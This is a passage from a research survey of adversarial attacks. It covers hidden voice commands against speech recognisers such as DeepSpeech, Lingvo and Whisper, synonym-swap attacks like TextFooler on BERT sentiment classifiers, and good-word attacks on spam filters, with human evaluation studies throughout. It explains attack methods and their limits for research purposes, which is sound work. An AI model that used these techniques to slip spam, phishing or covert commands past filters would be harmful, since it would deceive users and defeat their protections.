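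If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the X needs to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the A more certain. For the improved loss, Carlini and Wagner applied the loss from their image attack to each frame separately, so that strengthening a symbol that is already the most likely no longer lowers the loss. This needs a target symbol for every frame, so they ran the original attack first and kept the alignment it found. They also gave each frame its own constant c, because some letters are harder to produce than others and a single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one.

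The improvement narrowed the attack, which worked reliably only against greedy decoding, one of DeepSpeech's two decoding methods. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, then merges repeats and deletes blanks. The other method, beam search, follows many alignments at once and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text. With beam search, the attack often produced text close to the target but not identical.

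One-step attacks were much weaker on speech than on images. Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method, which had made an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, but could not get it to produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell quickly, then levelled off far above the value at which the transcript changes. They attributed this to the logarithms and other steps in the preprocessing, and to the recurrent network, which passes information from each frame to the next, applying its non-linear functions many times. They called it preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't extend to speech. One step could still cause an unspecified error, such as changing "sentence" to "sentense", but a misspelling like that is of little use to an attacker.

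The altered recordings were also fragile. A little random noise, too faint to affect the transcript of an ordinary recording, restored the original words or something close to them. Expectation over transformation made the attack survive such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, which roughly triples its amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB. Compression has no useful gradient, so the attackers computed the loss on the compressed audio but computed the gradient as if compression had left the sound unchanged. Individual steps were often wrong, but on average they went in the right direction.

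None of the recordings still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. The attackers also had the recogniser's parameters and fed it sound files directly. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes when they ran ten at once. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat, but expected others to solve the loudspeaker problem, as researchers had solved the equivalent problem for images.

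### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A perturbation at 2.8% of the peak is quiet but audible. A peak limit allows equally strong noise throughout the recording, including the pauses, where nothing masks it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) replaced the peak limit with a model of what people hear.

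They used an effect called frequency masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, so for each moment and each frequency in a recording there is a threshold below which an added sound goes unnoticed. MP3 files exploit the same effect. Qin and colleagues computed the thresholds from the original recording and penalised only the part of the perturbation that rose above them:

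> penalty = average over frequencies k of max( level of δ at k − threshold at k, 0 )

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB there adds nothing to the penalty and one of 46 dB adds 6. The optimiser can therefore make large changes during a loud vowel but almost none during silence.

Minimising this penalty from the start didn't work well, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the thresholds without losing the target sentence. The researchers first ran an attack like Carlini and Wagner's to get a small perturbation, then dropped the peak limit and let the optimiser move the noise to where the recording would cover it. They increased the penalty's weight when the attack was succeeding and reduced it when the attack stopped working.

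They attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser with a newer design than DeepSpeech. It transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attackers wanted. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake, though it got about 96% of the words right. The attackers, unlike ordinary speakers, could keep adjusting a recording until the transcript was perfect.

To find out what people heard, the researchers recruited 80 listeners online, asked them to wear headphones and discarded three who failed simple checks. Different groups answered different questions:

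| Answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This recording contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| "This is identical to the original" | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Two-thirds of listeners noticed noise in the earlier attack, even without the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% is small enough to be chance. When listeners heard the masked version and the original together and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The masked perturbation is therefore hard to notice in normal use, but listeners can sometimes detect it when they compare the two.

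### Through a loudspeaker

A recording played in a room reaches the microphone directly and then again as echoes from the walls. If a room had a single echo, half as strong and ten milliseconds late, a microphone sampling at 16 kHz would record the original plus a half-strength copy shifted by 160 samples. A real room adds thousands of copies, and their timing depends on the room's size and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

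Qin and colleagues optimised each perturbation for its average effect over 1,000 simulated random rooms, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with camera angles. They then tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack both failed completely in the new rooms. The attack optimised for rooms produced the exact target sentence 63% of the time, or 65% when somewhat larger perturbations were allowed. Even without an attack, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the recordings perfectly in these rooms.

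All the listeners noticed noise in these recordings, compared with 6% for unaltered ones. Masking lowered the share who noticed noise to 83%, but the attack's success rate fell to about 50%. Qin and colleagues had made some attacks that people rarely notice and others that still work in a simulated room, but none that did both well. They note that image attacks also need much larger changes when printed, and they say their recordings did not fully work when played over the air in a real room.

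Other researchers did make attacks work through real loudspeakers by accepting more noise or easier targets. Qin and colleagues describe two such attacks. CommanderSong hid commands in songs, with clearly larger changes to the music. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma produced recordings that worked over the air for phrases of two or three words, but often with large perturbations, one of which was louder than the original recording. An attacker who hides a command in a song can often accept audible distortion, since a listener may just blame the speaker or the recording, but someone trying to alter a colleague's dictated sentence has to keep the distortion smaller.

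Noise-like commands also became more practical. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* describes commands that rely on signal processing rather than on one model's parameters, so they are not tied to a particular recogniser, microphone or loudspeaker. However, they still sound like noise, so people nearby may notice them, a problem that ultrasound and adversarial examples were meant to solve.

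### Why attacks rarely transfer between recognisers

Companies don't publish the parameters of most voice assistants, so an attacker would like to create a recording using an open recogniser and play it to a closed one. Image attacks often transfer in this way. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether speech attacks also transfer.

To make transfer as easy as they could, the researchers trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which fixes the network's starting parameters and other random choices in training. They took 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a copy transcribe them as one of 11 target sentences, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 altered recordings, some with faint perturbations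 and some with strong ones. None produced its target sentence on another copy, and the target was never among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

Using the same seed made no difference, because graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order. The tiny rounding differences grow during training, so the finished recognisers behave differently. To check that the result was not peculiar to Carlini and Wagner's attack, the researchers repeated the test with projected gradient descent, which can produce much more confident errors. None of about 240,000 recordings transferred.

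These recordings all came from the same 98 originals, so they amount to far fewer than 240,000 independent trials. Even so, the result is hard to explain as bad luck. Attacks transferred only when the target was nearly what the speaker had said. The researchers targeted the recogniser's second choice of transcription, which for a recording of "Mary had a little lamb" might be "Mary belittled a lamb". These attacks transferred 6.5% of the time with low-confidence perturbations and 40% with high-confidence ones. For the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%.

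Some of the gap between speech and images comes from how researchers count success. An image attack often counts as transferring if the second classifier makes any mistake, while these speech attacks had to reproduce a whole sentence exactly. If the second recogniser had an independent 80% chance of getting each of 20 letters right, it would get the whole sentence right about 1% of the time.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the parts of a recogniser that prevent attacks from transferring. Changing DeepSpeech one part at a time didn't help, because the transfer rate stayed at zero. So they built a very small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies of each version, and measured how often a targeted attack on one copy worked on the others.

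| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 42% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a symbol per frame | 99% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| No fixed preprocessing | 60% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

The biggest improvement came from giving the whole clip one label, which makes the recogniser a classifier. The result for four digits fits the requirement that all four match exactly. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of the time. The last row suggests that recognisers' protection doesn't come from sound itself, but the comparison is strange because the researchers had to flatten each picture into a line and pass it through preprocessing designed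 for speech.

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that real recognisers will resist this kind of transfer, because a useful recogniser needs a large vocabulary and must handle long sentences. They extrapolate from a network of about 250,000 parameters, and their conclusion covers only attacks that must produce a chosen transcript.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the explanation. It argues that the earlier perturbations failed because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that the robustness of a perturbation may matter more than the similarity of the two recognisers. Its main example is CommanderSong, whose makers added random noise during optimisation. The songs they built on Kaldi, an open recogniser, also worked on a product from the Chinese company iFlytek. The higher transfer rates of high-confidence perturbations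 in the DeepSpeech tests support the same argument. But high confidence alone was not enough, since none of the recordings made with projected gradient descent transferred, although all were highly confident.

### Tests on recent recognisers

For years, most of this evidence came from a few ageing automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) criticized researchers for still attacking the same baselines, such as DeepSpeech2, after the field had moved on to other designs.

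Self-supervised recognisers, one of the newer designs, turned out to be much less resistant to transfer. They learn first from large amounts of speech without transcripts and then from transcribed speech. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and a later version of the same work, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, report that targeted attacks transfer between these recognisers. The prediction that real recognisers would resist targeted transfer therefore soon failed for an important family of them, even though they too have large vocabularies and transcribe long sentences.

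The weakness may not extend beyond self-supervised recognisers that use CTC. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes an attack that transfers well among them, and then tests it on Whisper-small. Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, works differently. One part of the network encodes the sound, and another writes the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does. The test measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

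Without an attack, Whisper-small's word error rate was about 4%. Four black-box attack methods, each in 12 configurations, changed it by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The average increase was between 0.33 and 0.54 points, or roughly one more wrong word in every 200 to 300. This is stronger evidence of resistance than an attack failing to produce a chosen sentence, because any additional wrong word would have raised the error rate. Since all four methods failed, the paper attributes the result to Whisper's design rather than to the attacks.

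In the same month, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reported transfer in the opposite direction. Its attack, built on Whisper-small, also worked on smaller and larger versions of Whisper and on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two self-supervised recognisers that use CTC. The attack alters learned speech features rather than adding noise to the sound wave, and a vocoder, a network that generates speech from such features, then produces a new recording. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks and targets. A newly generated recording can differ from the original at every sample, so the perturbation's peak is not a useful measure of this attack. The relevant test is whether people still hear the same words in a natural voice.

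White-box attacks on Whisper continue to improve. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) aims to suppress part of a transcript instead of replacing it, which resembles Carlini and Wagner's easiest task, turning speech into silence. On small versions of Whisper, the attackers could make the added sound less audible while keeping most of its effect. The paper also notes that earlier attacks on recognisers were not fully universal, meaning that a sound optimised for one recording did not reliably disrupt others. A universal sound would matter for disrupting live speech, because the attacker can't know in advance what people will say.

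The conflict between hiding an attack and making it transfer also appears in denoisers, programs that clean up speech in calls and hearing devices. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) applied masked perturbations to them. The attacks did not transfer between designs, or even between three versions of the same denoiser, Demucs. Perturbations trained on two versions made the third's output slightly worse but still intelligible. Other researchers had transferred attacks between denoisers, but with perturbations that people could hear.

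## Film reviews misread after a few words are swapped

An attack can change pixels or sound samples too slightly for people to notice, but anyone who compares two versions of a text can see that "terrible" has become "horrific", even though the meanings are close. Attacks on text therefore need a different limit. Researchers have mostly chosen meaning preservation, which requires that the correct answer for the altered text be the same as for the original.

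The usual test case is a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker tries to change the label by replacing a few words with synonyms. They can rewrite any word but normally see only the classifier's scores. Several published attacks succeed on more than 80% of reviews. Researchers disagree about how many of the altered reviews are adversarial examples, because the new label is correct if the swaps have turned a negative review into a positive one.

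### Why text has no agreed distance

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without changing how it looks. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* why the same method fails on text. If the attacker shifts every word's embedding slightly and then chooses the nearest real word, the resulting sentence usually reads oddly because every word has been replaced.

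Counting the changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changed either. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples involving BERT, a language model from Google that researchers often train further as a classifier. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but wrongly labelled it positive when "film" became "films". BERT also labelled "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" negative. When "just" replaced "hardly", the label became positive with 99.8% confidence, and a reader might well agree with it. Both edits change one word, as does adding or removing "not", which can reverse the meaning of almost any sentence.

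Distances between embeddings have a different fault, in that they can be small for words with opposite meanings. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many embeddings come from training a model to predict words from their surroundings. "Good" and "bad" both fit into "This movie is so …", so training tends to place them close together. Counter-fitting corrects for this by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart, but it works on single words, not whole sentences.

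Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, extend the formulation used for attacks on images to text, genes and other discrete inputs by letting the user choose how to measure the distance between the original and the altered input. For genes, this measure can be exact. DNA encodes each building block of a protein as a group of three letters, and several groups can encode the same one. Swapping between such groups leaves the protein unchanged, so these swaps have a distance of 0 and all other changes have an infinite distance. Using only swaps at distance 0, the attack cut a recurrent network's accuracy at recognising mouse gene sequences from 94.6% to 8.9%, and nobody had to check that the altered genes still made the same protein. Text has no comparable exact measure, so the researchers combined two rough ones,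 one based on averaged word embeddings and the other on the probability a language model assigns to each version.

Even a perfect measure of meaning would not always show whether a word swap changes the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an attack changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news text. This made the report false but did not change its topic, which was all the classifier had to identify.

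### Breeding a misleading review

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which had also worked on one-second speech clips. Their program starts with 60 copies of a review and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding table. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the sentence, and substitutes the one that most raises the wrong label's score.

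If none of the 60 copies fools the classifier, the program combines pairs of copies into new ones, for up to 20 rounds. It takes each word at random from one of the two parents, then changes one more word.

The researchers attacked a recurrent network that correctly classified 90% of reviews from the film site IMDB. They used 1,000 reviews that it had labelled correctly, limiting each to 100 words and allowing changes to at most 20% of its words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the one-word change without breeding succeeded on only 52%.

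One reviewer complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the network classified the review as negative with 78% confidence. The attack replaced the first two uses of "terrible" with "horrific" and the third with "horrifying", and also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The network then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence, though any reader would still see it as negative.

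To check the other examples, the researchers showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, whose answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The researchers took the average rating, 2.23, to mean that the difference was small, though it is only just below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

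### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced breeding with a faster search called TextFooler, which many later studies have examined. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding table.
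3. Discard any that are a different part of speech, or that change the whole sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences into embeddings.
4. Try the remaining replacements on the classifier. If any of them changes the label, keep the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most and go on to the next word.

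An invented review shows how this can go right or wrong. Suppose a classifier gives "A quiet film but hardly dull" a positive score of 0.80 and a negative score of 0.20. Without "quiet", the positive score is 0.70, so that word's influence is 0.10. Without "hardly", the positive score drops to 0.25 and the label changes. In that case TextFooler adds the fall in the old label's score to the rise in the new one's, which gives 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. "Hardly" therefore comes first, and three replacements pass the filters:

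| Replacement for "hardly" | Positive score | Sentence similarity | A person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely | 0.72 | 0.97 | positive |
| scarcely | 0.41 | 0.94 | positive |
| simply | 0.08 | 0.95 | negative |

Replacing a word in a positive film review with either "scarcely" or "simply" changes the classifier's label to negative. That label is wrong for "A quiet film but scarcely dull", which means the same as the original review, but right for "A quiet film but simply dull", which is a negative review. TextFooler chooses "simply" because its sentence similarity to the original is slightly higher, and counts the attack as a success.

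The ranking matters because there are too many combinations to try. A review of 20 words with 50 candidates for each has 20 × 50 = 1,000 possible single swaps. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words and 50³ = 125,000 ways to replace them, for a total of 142.5 million triple swaps. If any number of words may change, the total is 51²⁰, a 35-digit number. TextFooler uses 20 queries for the ranking and at most 50 for each word after that, so it never needs much more than 1,000. On film reviews averaging 20 words, it needed an average of 166 queries to attack BERT.

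The attack cut BERT's accuracy on these short reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When the researchers changed randomly chosen words instead of the most influential ones, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. On IMDB reviews, which averaged 215 words, the attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

Few of the altered reviews fooled other models. A recurrent network correctly labelled 85.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. This may be partly because TextFooler stops swapping words as soon as the label changes. Similarly, the smallest image perturbations transferred poorly to other models.

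Two native English speakers checked 100 altered short reviews. Their labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time, and they scored the similarity of the two versions at 0.91, where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. In one of the mistakes Jin and colleagues listed, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in a different sense.

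### Why a synonym can change the label

A classifier that has learned that "terrible" is negative should treat "horrific" the same way. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute failures to do so to accidental correlations between rare words and labels. Suppose that 10,000 rare words each occur in five training reviews, and that half of all reviews are positive. By chance, one word in 16, or about 625 words, would appear only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. The classifier may treat these words as evidence, and an attacker with enough synonyms to try can find them.

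Measurements in *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) fit this explanation. The words that TextFooler removed from Yelp customer reviews had occurred a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while the words it inserted had occurred a median of 19 times. Of the removed words, 73% had their highest relative frequency in the review's correct class, compared with only 45% of the replacements.

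### How many of the swaps are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that few of the swaps used real synonyms. One attack, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. For "recommend", WordNet lists "commend" under one sense and "urge" under another. Only "commend" fits in a review that reads "I highly recommend it", but PWWS can use either. Of 26,600 words it swapped in news texts, PWWS replaced 20.2% with a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym in the wrong sense.

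TextFooler's source of candidates did no better. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted table, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. These counts probably somewhat understate the number of acceptable replacements, since software had to guess which sense the writer intended, and a word can be acceptable without being in WordNet's list.

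Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten people recruited online rate each one from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. A 3 meant "not sure" and a 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked whether the original and altered texts were "similar". The researchers think this wording inflated their scores, because people call two long passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

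They then let people set the limits. Participants judged pairs of words and, later, pairs of passages altered under different limits. On average, they agreed that the meaning survived once the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. TextFooler had been much more lenient. Its paper gives 0.7 as the minimum for words, but both Morris's group and Hauser's describe the attack as using 0.5. In angles, 0.5 allows two embeddings to point 60 degrees apart, while 0.9 allows only about 26. The researchers ran TextFooler on BERT again with the new limits and a grammar checker:

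| Reviews | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with readers' limits | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of the fall in success came from the limit on words. Success on the short film reviews rose back to 52.9% without that limit, compared with 28.7% without the limit on sentences and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

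TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because it accepted worse replacements. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic one did slightly better, with success rates of 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the lenient ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

### Two objections to the thresholds

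Success rates of 5% to 14% may underestimate what a careful attacker could do. Hauser and colleagues object that the strict limits reject good swaps along with bad ones, because people accept some replacements with much lower similarity scores. Herel and colleagues blame the sentence encoders, which have trouble recognising antonyms, and think no threshold can fully correct this. They estimate that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks change the meaning. Attacks using their own encoder, trained on labelled texts, both fooled the classifier and satisfied human judges 1.2 to 5.1 times as often.

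Hauser and colleagues, however, judged the attacks themselves more harshly. They tested four attacks on BERT and showed online workers 100 individual swaps from each, with a few words of context. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"). For BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT's own predictions, only 3% did.

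Most attacks change several words, and the researchers called an altered text valid only if every swap in it was valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is roughly:

> p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's are valid, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

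The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the formula overestimates how many texts are valid, because readers who see several changes together are less likely to accept them. It could also underestimate the number. If some texts are easy to attack with good synonyms and others are not, the good swaps will be concentrated in the easy texts.

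Their other finding doesn't depend on this assumption. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original. Its minimum sentence similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29 degrees between consecutive versions. Three such steps in the same direction would add up to 86 degrees, reducing the similarity to the original to 0.07 even though each step met the minimum. When the researchers made TextFooler compare every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news texts and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

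### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They altered film and Yelp reviews using nine attacks on classifiers, then showed 378 people both altered and unaltered reviews. The participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

| Reviews | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
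|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

The paper reports that people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class. But they also disagreed with the official label of 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. For four of the attacks, including TextFooler and the genetic one, readers were not significantly less accurate than on unaltered text, but with BAE they did little better than chance. BAE and BERT-Attack both choose words that BERT predicts for a given position, and "good" and "bad" are often equally likely there.

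These results seem to conflict with the estimate that only 4% of TextFooler's examples are valid, but the two studies used different tests. Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve the meaning of a fragment, while Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for a label. In one review, the genetic attack changed "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly", which spoils the phrase without making anybody misjudge the reviewer's opinion. Most of TextFooler's altered reviews are therefore adversarial examples in the usual sense, but few would pass as paraphrases of the originals, although the attack's designers had also claimed that they would.

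Readers are less easily fooled about where the text came from. They picked out 45% of the changed words in the reviews they suspected, without knowing how many words had changed. But the study probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be. The researchers told participants in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, and half the reviews in its first part were altered. They also chose reviews evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. TextFooler usually changes far fewer words than that, and people became more suspicious as more words changed.

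### What an attacker needs

The strict standards make sense for testing whether a classifier handles synonyms correctly, but a spammer doesn't need to meet them. Kuleshov and colleagues altered a loan offer so that "your application has been accepted" became "your petition has been recognized". The classifier had labeled the original as spam with full confidence, but it gave the new version an 89% score for "not spam". The new wording is clumsy, but a reader can still tell that somebody is offering money and wants a form filled in.

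Morris and colleagues accept that their limits don't suit every attack. People who download a pirated document or watch an illegally streamed boxing match don't mind alterations, but somebody disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that fake news and phishing e-mails have to convince their readers, and that a hateful message fails if it no longer reads as hateful. They therefore decline to call any attack worse than its designers claimed, and ask researchers to say which system they have in mind.

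A study that needs thousands of altered reviews has to rely on automatic filters, but an attacker who wants to publish one fake review can read a dozen versions and keep the best. Under the readers' limits, about one attack in nine still succeeded on short film reviews, which would be enough for such an attacker. Hauser and colleagues would rather see researchers report a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis than 80% to 90% with nonsense.

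### Language models as writers and judges

Automatic checks still passed poor replacements after these criticisms. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or, like BAE, replaces them with a masked language model's predictions. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the examples they checked preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The sample was narrow, since all the texts came from a fact-checking dataset. Nearly all of them also targeted a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

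*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) also applied two older attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to scientific papers that language models were reviewing. In one sentence, TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", which is odd but doesn't change the scientific claim. BERT-Attack did change the claim, by replacing "implicit" with "explicit" in "implicit relation discovery". If a review score changes after a swap like that, the new score may be a correct response to the altered claim.

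Larger language models can write a whole new sentence instead of replacing words one at a time. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to generate attacks without querying the target. The paper reports that the results preserve the meaning and sound natural, but only four people checked them.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares rewrites by people and by language models, both meant to fool a classifier that separates truthful from deceptive statements. A separate group of 349 participants judged how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. The language models' versions scored as well as the originals, and the people's scored worse. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human versions, about 24% of those remaining. Judging against a summary is a looser test than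 comparing two texts word by word, because a rewrite can change any detail the summary leaves out.

Language models have begun to replace the human judges too. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for an attacker who sees only the classifier's label and can send few queries, and it uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge the altered film reviews. GPT-4o gave 66% of them their original label and rated 38% as fluent. For four rival attacks, it gave between 61% and 66% of the reviews their original label. It had labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so many of the swaps affected its answer. The swaps may have changed the meaning of the reviews or fooled GPT-4o as well as the target classifier, and only human readers could tell which.

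## Added sentences, typing errors and hidden characters

Replacing a word with a synonym can change what a review means, so some attackers keep the original words. They add text that doesn't affect the right answer, misspell words in ways a reader can correct, or change the character codes without changing what appears on the screen.

### Innocent words in spam

Spammers were using the first two methods by the early 2000s. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes senders who added harmless words to their e-mails and broke up words typical of spam with stray punctuation. The recipient can see the added words, but the e-mail is still an advertisement, so "spam" remains the right label.

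The most popular filters were naive Bayes classifiers, which give each e-mail a score:

> score = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + sum over words of log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

The first term reflects how common spam is in general. Each word raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate e-mail. With natural logarithms, a word 20 times as common in spam adds about 3.0, and a word five times as common in legitimate e-mail subtracts about 1.6. If an e-mail scores 4 points above the filter's threshold, adding three words of the second kind lowers its score by 4.8 and gets it through. The filter is linear, so small contributions add up, as they do across the pixels of an image.

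Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which every change costs the spammer something. The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise:

> minimise the total cost of the changes such that the score falls by at least the gap

The gap is the distance from the e-mail's score to the threshold. Finding the lowest-cost way to close it closely resembles the search for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, which Szegedy and colleagues took up nine years later, except that the spammer minimizes cost instead of distance. Suppose that adding an innocent word costs 1, and that misspelling the e-mail's one incriminating word costs 1.5 and removes its 3.0 points. Misspelling that word and adding one innocent word lowers the score by 4.6 at a cost of 2.5, while adding three innocent words costs 3. If getting the e-mail delivered is worth only 2 to the spammer, neither disguise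 is worthwhile. Dalvi and colleagues also designed a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move, but they assumed that each side knows everything about the other.

Real spammers had to guess which words a filter considered innocent. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two tests of the filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. When he padded spam with random words, only 0.04% of it got through. He then sent one user 10,000 padded e-mails, each with a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived, and found a small set of words that got spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop the second attack.

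Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but sets its weights differently, on about 500,000 e-mails that Hotmail users had labelled. Random dictionary words made an e-mail look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Other methods worked better:

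| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test e-mails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words in online discussions | 898 | 845 | none |
| Words much commoner in ordinary text than in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| The first good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| The best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

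For the last two methods, the attacker starts with an e-mail that the filter only just blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the e-mail through is a good word. This black-box attack requires only the filter's decisions. Sending 60,000 test e-mails may be worthwhile for a spammer with ten million to deliver, but not for one attacking a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

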